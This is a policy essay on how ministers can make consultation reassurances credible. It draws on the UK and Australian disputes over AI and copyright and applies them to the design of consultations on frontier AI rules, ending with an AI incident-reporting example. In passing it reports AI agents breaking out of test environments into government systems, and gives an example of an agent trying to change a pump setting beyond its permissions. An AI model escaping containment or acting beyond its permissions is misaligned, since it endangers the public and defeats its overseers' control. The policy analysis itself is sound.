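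Suppose a consultation respondent thinks ministers are equally likely to be sincere or bluffing when they offer a reassurance. As an illustrative guess, suppose 30 in 100 sincere governments would pass a law ruling out the option they had preferred, but only 5 in 100 bluffing ones would. If ministers pass the law, the respondent's estimate that they are sincere should rise from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. If they do not, it should fall only to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%. Refusing to legislate is weak evidence of bad faith because most sincere governments also dislike binding themselves while technology and foreign court rulings are changing.

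Ministers also cannot make every reassurance credible at once. If they pass a law against the opt-out exception, creators can believe that it won't be introduced, but a developer who supported it can fairly say that the government is no longer open to persuasion. A government that wants to prove it is still open needs to take other steps that require time or effort, such as delaying its decision so that it can read the replies, as Ofsted did, or assessing the options it dislikes as carefully as the one it likes.

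### Experiments on repairing trust

Researchers on organisations have found that what people can say to win back trust depends on what they are accused of. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed participants a video of a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. Some participants heard that the accountant had not known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. Others heard that the accountant had done it on purpose to please a client, a failure of integrity. The accountant then either apologised or denied responsibility.

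An apology restored more trust than a denial when the allegation concerned competence, but less when it concerned integrity. This is because people give one dishonest act more weight than one mistake, the same tendency Terwel used to explain his results on carbon storage. Admitting dishonesty therefore damages trust more than the remorse repairs it, while admitting a mistake and promising to improve helps restore it.

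In a second experiment, participants later learned whether the accused person was guilty. Denial worked better than apology when the evidence cleared the person, but worse when it confirmed their guilt. A minister who denies having already decided therefore risks losing more trust than one who apologises, if journalists or leaked documents later show that the decision had been made.

Ministers running a consultation often neither confirm nor deny that they have made a decision, and say that they cannot prejudge the result. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested this kind of answer in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, with participants from two countries. When the accusation concerned integrity, refusing to confirm or deny it repaired trust as poorly as an apology, because it left the question of guilt open. When the accusation concerned competence, it did as badly as a denial, because it gave no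 sign that the person had learned anything. This puts ministers in an awkward position, because it may well be true that the government has not decided.

Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, studied what people do with money after someone lets them down. Participants started each of seven rounds with $6, which they could keep or pass to a partner. Any money they passed tripled, and the partner could send back $9 or nothing. On average, passing on the $6 earned more than keeping it only if the chance of getting $9 back was above two in three.

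The researchers had the partner keep everything in early rounds and behave well later. Participants who had only lost money came to trust the partner again after a run of good behaviour, and did so faster if the partner promised to change. If the partner had also lied to them, a promise sped up the recovery less, and their trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and the same run of good behaviour.

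The findings on denial, silence and lying, which all bear on doubts about a government's integrity, suggest that ministers do more lasting harm by giving an assurance that turns out to be false than by openly announcing an unwelcome plan. But the participants dealt with a stranger for small sums or judged an invented job applicant, and the researchers made it clear what the person had done wrong. Creators and ministers disagree about what ministers did wrong. When it is unclear whether ministers misjudged an issue or misled people about it, they have a strong incentive to apologise for misjudging it.

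### Britain: from an open mind to a reset

In February 2025, the month the copyright consultation closed, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, denied a charge against his integrity by saying he had an open mind. On 22 May he expressed regret in the Commons about the handling of the consultation, which was closer to an apology for poor judgement. Neither statement won over the House of Lords, which defeated the government over the data bill again in early June. Peers gave way later that month, by which time the bill contained the reporting duties. They probably did so more because of the convention that unelected peers eventually yield to elected MPs than because they had come to trust Kyle.

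The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, appeared before a Lords committee on 13 January 2026. Baroness Keeley, who chaired the session, asked them to follow Australia and rule out a broad copyright exception. According to the committee's transcript, Kendall said the government was having "a genuine reset moment", and used "genuine" or "genuinely" four times in that answer. Nandy said ministers had not yet made a decision.

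Nandy also said that it had been "a mistake to start with a preferred model", and that the government had learned from the consultation that the options affected parts of the creative industries very differently. Kim's experiments suggest this was the right form of apology, because she admitted a lack of knowledge and said what the government had since learned. Kendall was less careful, calling it "probably the wrong approach" to come out with a preferred option, "not least not a terribly popular" one. A sceptical musician could conclude that she regretted the reaction more than the decision.

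The most convincing evidence at the hearing came from Oliver Ilott, the senior official for AI in Kendall's department. He asked the committee to imagine him quoting a novel in a book review on his blog. The novelist might have opted out of AI training elsewhere, but nothing in the blog's code would mark the quoted paragraph as hers, so a developer's software could not detect that the opt-out applied. Nandy then conceded that the government had no workable opt-out proposal "on the table". That concession is easier to believe than a claim of open-mindedness, because a government that secretly wanted the exception would face the same technical problem.

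When a peer asked what role the government would take in an opt-out system, Kendall declined to answer because doing so would suggest that ministers backed that option. She had apparently learned to avoid signalling a preference. Her refusal made the government's position harder to misread but left the committee without the assurance it had asked for.

Nandy reported a "broad consensus forming in the middle" among the technology companies and creators in the government's working groups, on what government should do and what it should leave to industry. Two months later, in its report of 18 March, the UK government wrote that there was "no consensus" on how to meet its objectives for copyright. Both statements can be true, because Nandy was describing the roles of government and industry and the report was about the policy itself, but someone who had heard only the first would have been surprised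 by the second.

### Withdrawn, but not ruled out

Ministers had changed their position by March. Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, later wrote that many creators were relieved. APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters in Australia and New Zealand, reported in March that Britain had reversed its position.

The reassurance was limited, because ministers had withdrawn only their preference for the copyright exception. They proposed no replacement and did not promise to reject the exception if new evidence favoured it. British creators also had reason to read the wording closely, because an earlier minister had withdrawn an exception with no opt-out in February 2023 and another government proposed a milder one 22 months later.

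Foreign campaigners were less cautious. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of film, music, publishing and other creative groups, listed the UK in November among governments that had considered weakening copyright for AI and then declined to. Its list also included Hong Kong, whose government had told legislators in February 2025 that it would go ahead with an exception. The coalition seems to have counted plans as dropped when they had not yet been enacted.

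With the March report, ministers gave a second kind of reassurance by promising to act for creators. They said they would work on open disclosure of training data, tools that let creators control their work, labels for AI-generated content, and digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or face. None of this work had a legal deadline.

Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on, and more than 10,000 people signed it. The government replied on 27 August that it would look at best practice on disclosure as part of the review it had announced in March. The same month, Keeley (2026) argued again for protecting musicians in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*. Ministers had not made the Australian-style promise she had asked for in January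 or introduced new protections.

On 13 October Dinenage wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries, with six questions. The first was which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, because the government had reorganised its departments and the committee could not tell. In the letter she also asked:

- when the government would open its consultation on digital replicas, which it had scheduled for the summer
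- whether it had set up a taskforce on labelling, and still expected an interim report in the autumn
- when it would publish its review of the tools creators can use to control their work
- how it was supporting collective licensing, including for small and independent creators
- how it was making sure that its AI strategy took account of copyright

She asked for answers by 30 October.

The dates allow a small comparison between legally binding and voluntary commitments. Ministers met Parliament's deadline of 18 March for the report and the economic assessment, but missed the summer date they had set themselves for the digital replicas consultation. A reorganisation of government may explain the delay, though legal duties survive such changes more reliably than ministers' intentions. Kyle, Kendall and Nandy had each given assurances in person, and by October a select committee had to ask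 who was now responsible for them.

Still, the legal deadline is poor evidence of ministers' sincerity, because peers had forced it on them. It protected creators but did not show them what ministers wanted, and it guaranteed only a report. In that report, the government described its evidence on how copyright affects AI in the UK as "limited and uncertain" and proposed to collect more.

### Australia's promises to artists

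On 26 October 2025, Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception in a press release, *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*. She said such an exception would let developers use creators' works "for free and without permission", and that ruling it out gave creators certainty. When Keeley later asked British ministers to copy Australia, she told them that creators had shown "great warmth" towards what its government had done.

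Technology companies had been lobbying for the copyright exception for a couple of months before the government ruled it out. The next morning, a radio presenter asked Rowland why the government hadn't done so weeks earlier. She answered that the government had been clear from the outset that it would not weaken copyright law, according to a transcript from the Attorney-General's Department. ARIA (2025), which represents record companies, thanked her for "standing firmly".

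She and her colleagues repeated the promise for months. In March 2026 she told an industry event that she had been "extremely proud" to rule out the exception (APRA AMCOS, 2026). The Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) quoted the government telling senators that it had "provided certainty" to creators.

Creators acted as if they were still uncertain. In May, 18 media and creative organisations issued a joint statement opposing any reopening of the law, according to Australasian Lawyer. Independent senator David Pocock alleged that ministers were considering a copyright carve-out in exchange for at least $50bn of investment in data centres and a fund of roughly $350m a year for the creative sector. Ministers rejected this as inaccurate. AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech's copyright violations* (2026) reported that songwriters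 and authors took an open letter signed by more than 7,000 people to Parliament House at the start of July.

The prime minister then made a stronger promise. Albanese (2026) said in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news "without the artist's control", including control over the price. He added, "Anything less, is theft." He said the law would spell this out, and that he aimed to bring legislation on AI standards to Parliament early in 2027. In *No free pass for AI*, the law firm Hamilton Locke presented the speech to its clients as confirmation that copyright would stay protected.

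Two months later, on 15 September, Pocock tabled in the Senate slides from a government consultation that set out two schemes. In the first, collecting societies or a central administrator would license works to developers and share out the payments, and the licences could cover artists who had never joined. In the second, a developer that had signed enough licensing deals to meet a quota could train on everything else without further payment. Under either scheme, artists who wanted to refuse would have to "digitally protect" their work.

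Pocock told the Senate that the government was saying one thing in public and proposing another in private. The opposition's legal spokesperson, Michaelia Cash, called the plan "precisely what the government said it had ruled out", Information Age reported.

### Whether Australia broke its word

Ministers denied any reversal. According to EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026), Rowland said on 29 September that the government was considering a wide range of approaches, favoured voluntary licensing and was not pursuing a broad exception. Labor said it was still consulting and wanted artists to have control and be paid.

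Her press release supports part of this defence. In October 2025, below the statement ruling out an exception, she announced that a group of experts and industry representatives would examine "a new paid collective licensing framework" for AI. Anyone who read that far knew that some kind of compulsory or semi-compulsory scheme was possible. The slides also presented options for discussion, and governments drop many such options.

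The two schemes compare with the two promises as follows.

| Promise | Collective licensing scheme | Quota scheme |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: no exception that lets developers use works "for free and without permission" | Developers would pay, but could use works whose owners had never agreed | Developers could use works outside their deals without paying or asking |
| July 2026: no training without the artist's control, including control of the price | Artists could refuse by protecting their work, but an organisation would negotiate the price | Artists could refuse in the same way, but most could not set a price |

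Cash was right about the quota scheme. Under it, a painter whose work fell outside the deals would face the effects Rowland had described when she ruled out an exception. Cash overstated the case against collective licensing, which Rowland had openly kept under consideration. But both schemes are hard to reconcile with Albanese's comments about price, which he made while the government was already working on licensing options.

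Rowland had ruled out only a legal device, but artists took this as a promise that its consequences were ruled out too. The News/Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' group, and about 60 other organisations made this point to Albanese on 19 October, when they called the proposals a broad exception "in all but name". British ministers left themselves similar room by withdrawing a preference for one kind of exception. A promise about the outcome would be harder to evade, for instance that no developer will train on a novelist's books without her consent.

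The Australian government should worry most about the charge of deception, given what happened to trust in the seven-round money game. If artists believe that Albanese meant his promise in July and then changed his mind under pressure from investors, he can probably regain their trust by keeping his word from now on. If they believe officials were preparing the quota scheme while he spoke, further promises will do less to regain it. The slides do not show when he learned of the scheme or whether he supported it, so they cannot settle which account is right.

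### How stakeholders acted on the reassurances

Stakeholders' public praise for a reassurance is poor evidence that they believed it, because praise is as easy to give as the reassurance was. Creators also make a promise harder to break by publicising it, so a record company that doubted Albanese had as much reason to praise him as one that believed him. On the day of his speech, ARIA (2026) said that he "could not have been clearer" and repeated his words about theft. The Digital Creators Coalition quoted the same passage back to him on 2 November, when it accused his government of appearing to reverse its position.

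What people spend time and money on is stronger evidence, and none of the statements in either country ended a campaign. Rowland's denial on 29 September had no visible effect. In October, all 23 members of a British alliance wrote to the Australian government to oppose an opt-out (Creators' Rights Alliance, *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*, 2026). In November, APRA launched a campaign called "Not theirs to take", with ARIA among its supporters, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026), an article from a think tank that opposes the schemes. Most signatories of the October and November letters came from outside Australia, so the letters are better evidence of how far alarm had spread among organised right holders than of what Australian artists thought.

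Developers did not treat the October 2025 promise as final either. OpenAI was still pressing for a change in the law in September 2026. Anthropic told a parliamentary committee that it understood the government was considering "some sort of conditional approval". Companies rarely lobby to change decisions they think are settled. Both sides apparently judged that a position the government had announced but not put into law could still change.

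The British withdrawal in March changed what creators asked for. Before it, their main demand was that ministers abandon the exception. Afterwards, the petition and Dinenage's letter were about disclosure, labelling, licensing and digital replicas. Creators were still dissatisfied, but they were now asking for a policy rather than trying to block one, which suggests that they believed the immediate threat had passed. By then ministers had dropped the exception as their preferred option. For more than a year before that, they had said their minds were open and persuaded hardly anyone.

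The two legal duties had a more modest effect. They gave creators a date to wait for and an assessment of all four options to use in their arguments, and the fight over the data bill stopped once the duties became law. Nobody can tell how much of that was due to the duties and how much to peers' reluctance to keep blocking elected MPs.

Licensing deals would be the best measure of whether people believe the reassurances, because the prospect of free access discourages such deals. Right holders in both countries say the licensing market is growing. But the British market grew while the government still officially preferred the opt-out exception, so American lawsuits may have contributed more to that growth than ministers' statements did.

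Australian ministers can still back their reassurances with a commitment that is hard to reverse. If the legislation planned for early 2027 gives artists control over price, a later government would need a vote in Parliament to remove that control. Until they see the text, songwriters and developers considering data centres both have good reason to keep lobbying.

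## Designing consultations on frontier AI rules

British ministers announced their preference on copyright in a consultation paper, but on frontier AI they have begun to announce preferences before publishing one. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing of models before release should not become a legal duty. His reason, Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Anyone who answers a future consultation on testing will already know Reynolds's view.

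### How frontier AI differs from copyright

A few companies hold most of the technical knowledge about frontier models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, has more than 100 specialists, but they can access those models only if developers agree. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor disclosure of incidents. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament as AI minister that officials had worked for weeks with developers and the US government to keep AISI's access.

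A developer that dislikes a proposed rule can threaten to share less information with officials, a threat musicians could not make in the copyright dispute.

Some of the evidence is also secret. AISI found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. Officials can publish that result, but a full account of how the tools did it might help attackers, so a respondent who doubts the conclusion can't check the details behind it.

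AI capabilities can change while a consultation is open. The MPs described AI agents that had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. People who responded before those incidents would have given different views afterwards.

The public bears much of the risk from frontier AI, but each person has little reason to reply to a consultation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule would remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident costing Britain £10 billion. The rule would be worth £1 million a year, or about 1.4p to each of 69 million residents. A developer that would pay £500,000 a year to comply has more than 30 million times as much at stake as any one resident. Unlike the general public, creators had unions and trade bodies to send them template letters.

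### The European code

The fullest attempt to deal with these problems is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models, invited people to help draft it on 30 July 2024. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, small firms, academics, safety experts, right holders and civil-society groups.

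The AI Office picked the chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had put themselves forward. According to the European Commission, they ran four working groups, whose members could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs also held separate workshops for model providers, because the code was mainly for them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access.

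The chairs published drafts of the code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They planned to finish in May but published the final text on 10 July, three weeks before the duties took effect.

The drafts changed in substance. The second draft listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. In the third, the chairs moved it to a list of further risks for developers to consider. Members of the European Parliament protested. One of them, Brando Benifei, later said that he and others had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final text.

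IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that industry groups mostly called the code too restrictive, while civil-society and safety groups thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. Complaints from both sides don't show that the chairs got the balance about right, because a chair who compromises between a reasonable demand and an unreasonable one will also annoy both sides.

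*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code. It attributes this partly to legislators adding general-purpose AI to the AI Act late and leaving the duties loosely specified. The drafters therefore had more to decide, and influence over the details mattered more to the companies.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

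Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is weak evidence that a company trusted the process, because the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign, and the Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Meta's refusal to sign is likewise weak evidence of distrust, since the company had the same access as its rivals and objected to the code's contents.

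### California, Britain and Congress

California separated the evidence from the proposal more clearly. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and asked a group of academics for advice. They published a draft report in March 2025, took comments for about three weeks and published the final version in June. They recommended openness about safety practices, outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but endorsed no bill. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, then added disclosure and incident-reporting duties to a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

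SB 53 may be a success for consulting early, but the experts began their work after Newsom's veto had already shown what he would refuse. SB 53 also required much less of developers than the vetoed bill, so some companies may have accepted it for that reason and not because the process was fairer.

Britain has no frontier AI law and no timetable for one. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November 2026 that international principles should come first, and he hopes for a G20 agreement in November 2027 (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Other ministers have signalled different things. Narayan said at Labour's party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026), and on 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, *Building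 a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). The statements are compatible, but a safety charity and a developer could each quote the one it preferred.

In the US Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft AI bill on 4 June 2026. They wanted comments from industry, researchers and the public before introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

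In July they turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports and set stricter requirements for larger developers. A month later, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

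### A company's draft

Anthropic had meanwhile written another draft and had been circulating it confidentially to members of Congress. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would have let the government block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

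Under the draft, independent evaluators would have checked developers' models, and developers could have paid them. But nobody would have licensed the evaluators, and Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though he preferred the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and AI systems that do AI research.

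It is proper for a company to suggest a law, and regulated firms often do. The harm comes if legislators adopt the company's text and then consult on it as their own preference, because respondents can't tell whose reasons they are answering. The leak prevented this, and within four days Anthropic admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The bill leaked before a sponsor introduced it, so critics did not face a politician with a public position to defend. Governments could let critics respond this early without a leak by publishing any draft law that a company sends them. Companies might then make their suggestions by phone, so governments would also have to publish records of their meetings with companies, including calls.

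### Gathering evidence before naming an option

Officials who know little about a technology have good reason to consult on it before they favour an outcome. The 1990 goal-setting experiment gives this some support, because students rated an early say as fairer than a late one. California consulted first and still legislated within a year.

Gathering evidence before proposing rules is slow. California's experts published their final report nearly nine months after the veto of SB 1047, and the models had changed by then. A call for evidence on frontier AI will also draw mostly on AI companies, because they have most of the evidence. Before the call opens, the UK's AI Security Institute could reduce this imbalance by publishing findings from its own tests, except those that would help attackers.

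An evidence stage is useful only if nobody has already announced a preferred outcome. In Britain, it would have to begin by acknowledging what Reynolds told the BBC. Canada's minister had also spoken before his department asked neutral questions, and critics paid more attention to his remarks than to the questions.

### Stating a preference and what would change it

If ministers said in a British consultation paper that they leaned against a legal testing duty because developers might withhold their models, respondents could address that reason. A law firm could examine what developers did after similar rules took effect elsewhere, and a hospital could say how much it would lose without the newest model.

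The evidence for this design is indirect. Bies's survey suggests that giving reasons helps, but nobody has tested whether naming a condition for changing course does. Naming one is also risky, because if ministers ignore a condition that someone has met, they break a specific promise, which is harder to forgive than breaking a vague one.

Frontier AI differs from copyright because developers control the proof if ministers say they would change their minds on evidence that developers will stay. Any developer could then block the rule by hinting that it might leave. Ministers should therefore choose conditions that no single respondent can bring about or prevent. They could use experience with the European code, since most large developers signed it and still sell models in the EU. But the EU has about six and a half times as many people as Britain, so a developer would lose far more by leaving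 it.

### Saying what is not open

Respondents to the British consultation on copyright and AI would have had to guess much less if the government had stated plainly which questions were already settled. The US government was open about its direction when it asked for ideas on an AI action plan, and few people seem to have called that request a sham.

Closing a question means the government receives fewer replies, and in England it could make a consultation unlawful if a statute or promise required ministers to consult on that question. A more serious worry is that ministers will close a question to avoid arguing about it. The consultation paper should therefore state who closed the question, when and by what authority. Participants in the European code could not reopen the duties placed on developers, because a parliament had voted for them. Reynolds's comments to the BBC, by contrast, did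 not close any question.

### Publishing responses and what changed

Replying to comments has the best support of the design choices, from the Vietnam trial, in which every firm asked to comment also got a reply. The comments changed little in the rule, so much of the benefit may come from explaining why suggestions were rejected.

Explaining what each argument in a consultation changed takes a lot of staff time. The officials who worked through the British copyright responses had an average of 144 each to read, and writing such explanations would have taken longer. Successive drafts, like those of the European code, show readers what changed but not why.

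The main objection is that developers will not send sensitive information if officials publish it. Officials can withhold it and still disclose that it exists, who sent it and which parts of the decision rest on it. A safety charity that reads "three developers told us in confidence that this would delay releases by six months" can at least ask whether AISI checked the claim.

### Equal access and an independent chair

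The students in Terwel's study trusted a board more when it heard both sides, but equal hearings are harder to arrange when one side knows far more than the other. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) warned that consumer organisations with few resources struggle to take part in the obscure process of writing technical standards.

Suppose a company has five full-time policy staff and a charity has one half-time specialist. A two-week comment period gives the company 50 working days of effort and the charity five. Eight weeks would give them 200 and 20, which is the same ratio, but if a useful response takes 15 days' work, the charity could write one only in the longer period. Governments could also pay outside groups for their time, or give a few of their experts security clearance.

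Officials need extra time with companies to learn facts about models, such as how a developer detects a misbehaving agent. Companies will cite their understanding of the models as a reason for this time, but it is a much weaker reason when the question is how much risk the public should accept, because developers are no more expert on that than nurses. Officials could hold technical sessions with developers alone, publish a note of what they learned, and discuss the policy with everyone present.

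An independent chair can make these separations more believable, because someone without a stake in the outcome decides who speaks and what the next draft says. The European code is the only large test of this, and it does not show whether participants trusted the chairs more than they would have trusted officials. One drawback was delay, as the drafting ran about two months late.

Voters can't remove a chair, which also raises a question of accountability. The British MPs thought decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". A chair could reasonably run the drafting of test methods or report forms, and leave ministers to decide how dangerous a model must be before the state stops it.

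### A date for review

A rule written for 2026 models may be useless by 2028. Hashim criticised Anthropic's draft on these grounds, because it would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If a rule has a review date, people who lost the argument know when they can try again.

Ministers should put the review date in law, because legal deadlines were kept more reliably than voluntary ones in the copyright dispute. However, a review date gives companies less reason to invest in a compliance system that might last only two years. A company that dislikes the rule may also delay complying in the hope that it will be scrapped at the review.

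A fixed review date may come too late. Legislators can also require a review after certain events, for example within 60 days of any incident in which an AI system escapes its developer's control. Someone independent would have to decide whether an incident qualified, or ministers could avoid a review by calling it something else.

### When a government decides first

All of these steps take time, and a government sometimes has good reasons to act faster. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that an incident involving AI agents could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Advance notice can also defeat a rule. If a government consults for two months on banning the release of a model's weights (the files that let anyone run it), the developer can publish them during the consultation, and nobody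 can recall the copies.

Officials can roughly estimate whether a rule is too urgent to delay for consultation. Suppose the rule would prevent a £10 billion accident that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. An eight-week delay would cost about £15 million on average (£10 billion × 1% × 8/52). If officials expect the comments to save £40 million by fixing mistakes in the rule, they should consult first. If the accident has a 10% chance of happening in any year, the delay would cost about £154 million and they should act first.

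The people who want to act quickly also supply the 10% figure, often from evidence they can't publish, so their claims of urgency should be checked, as the European Ombudsman's 2025 finding against the Commission shows. American agencies that skip public comment for "good cause" must state their reasons with the rule.

To be candid, a government that has already decided on a rule because it thinks waiting is dangerous would announce the rule as a decision, not a proposal. It would explain the danger and show any secret evidence to people outside the ministry, such as a committee of cleared MPs, who could say publicly whether the evidence supports the claim. The rule would expire after, say, nine months unless ministers consulted properly and renewed it. Ministers would then have to make the case for keeping the rule, whereas an ordinary review would let them keep it by doing nothing.

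Consulting afterwards is not worthless, judging by the 1990 experiment, but ministers should not pretend that the decision is still open.

### Example: a duty to report AI incidents

On 12 October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would protect services such as hospitals and water. One idea was reporting near misses. For example, a safeguard might stop an AI agent at a water company from changing a pump setting it has no permission to touch. Nobody would be hurt, and probably nobody outside the company would know.

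Ministers said they would consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out, but did not mention patients' groups, unions or safety charities. Given the Court of Appeal's 2025 ruling on the police, leaving these groups out is probably lawful as long as ministers do not present the process as a formal consultation.

Suppose ministers want developers and operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours and near misses within 30 days. They could consult in two ways.

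- **Quick consultation, three months in all.** Officials meet developers privately, then publish a paper that names the rule as their preferred option without giving reasons. Respondents have four weeks. When critics complain, a minister says that the government's mind is open.
- **Staged consultation, nine months in all.** AISI publishes an anonymised list of known incidents, and officials take evidence for eight weeks. They then publish a paper saying that the duty to report serious incidents is settled and that they lean towards the two deadlines. They would lengthen the 72 hours if operators showed that reporting takes engineers away from containing an incident. They publish their meetings, explain what the responses changed, and set a review after 18 months.

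To isolate the effect of the process, suppose that both end in the same rule.

| Party | After the quick consultation | After the staged consultation | Confidence in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Content, since it spoke to officials early | Slightly annoyed at losing that advantage, but reports about as much | Low, because no study covers firms this powerful |
| Hospital or water company | Learns of the rule late and reports grudgingly, especially near misses | Understands the rule sooner and reports more near misses | Moderate on the direction, low on the size |
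| Safety charity | Suspects a deal with developers and does not believe the minister | Trusts the process more, but still wants a power to stop dangerous models | Moderate |
| Member of the public | Does not notice | Does not notice | High |

The middle rows matter most, because the rule depends on people volunteering information that inspectors can't easily find. Suppose there are 100 near misses a year and firms report 40 of them after the quick consultation. In a chemical safety trial in Vietnam, being asked to comment made firms 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to admit an inspector. If the staged consultation raised reporting by 8 points, firms would report 48. Applying the trial's result to near-miss reporting is generous, and the true effect could easily be zero.

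The government would struggle to tell whether the kind of consultation affected the share of near misses that firms reported. It could estimate that share by checking how many near misses discovered independently by AISI or journalists had also been reported by firms. If firms had reported four of ten such incidents, the estimated reporting rate would be 40%, with a standard error of about 15 points. Reliably detecting a rise from 40% to 48% would take roughly 600 independently discovered incidents under each kind of consultation.

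The staged consultation also starts the reporting duty six months later, which loses 20 reports on these figures. At a gain of eight reports a year, it would take two and a half years to recover that loss. A ministry that cared only about the number of reports might sensibly choose the quick version, unless the evidence stage also produced a better rule, such as a definition of "near miss" that hospitals could use.

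Ministers could treat parts of the duty differently. They could impose the 72-hour rule for serious incidents quickly and say openly that they had decided it. They could take the slower route for near misses, which are the hardest to define and where the government most needs firms to cooperate.
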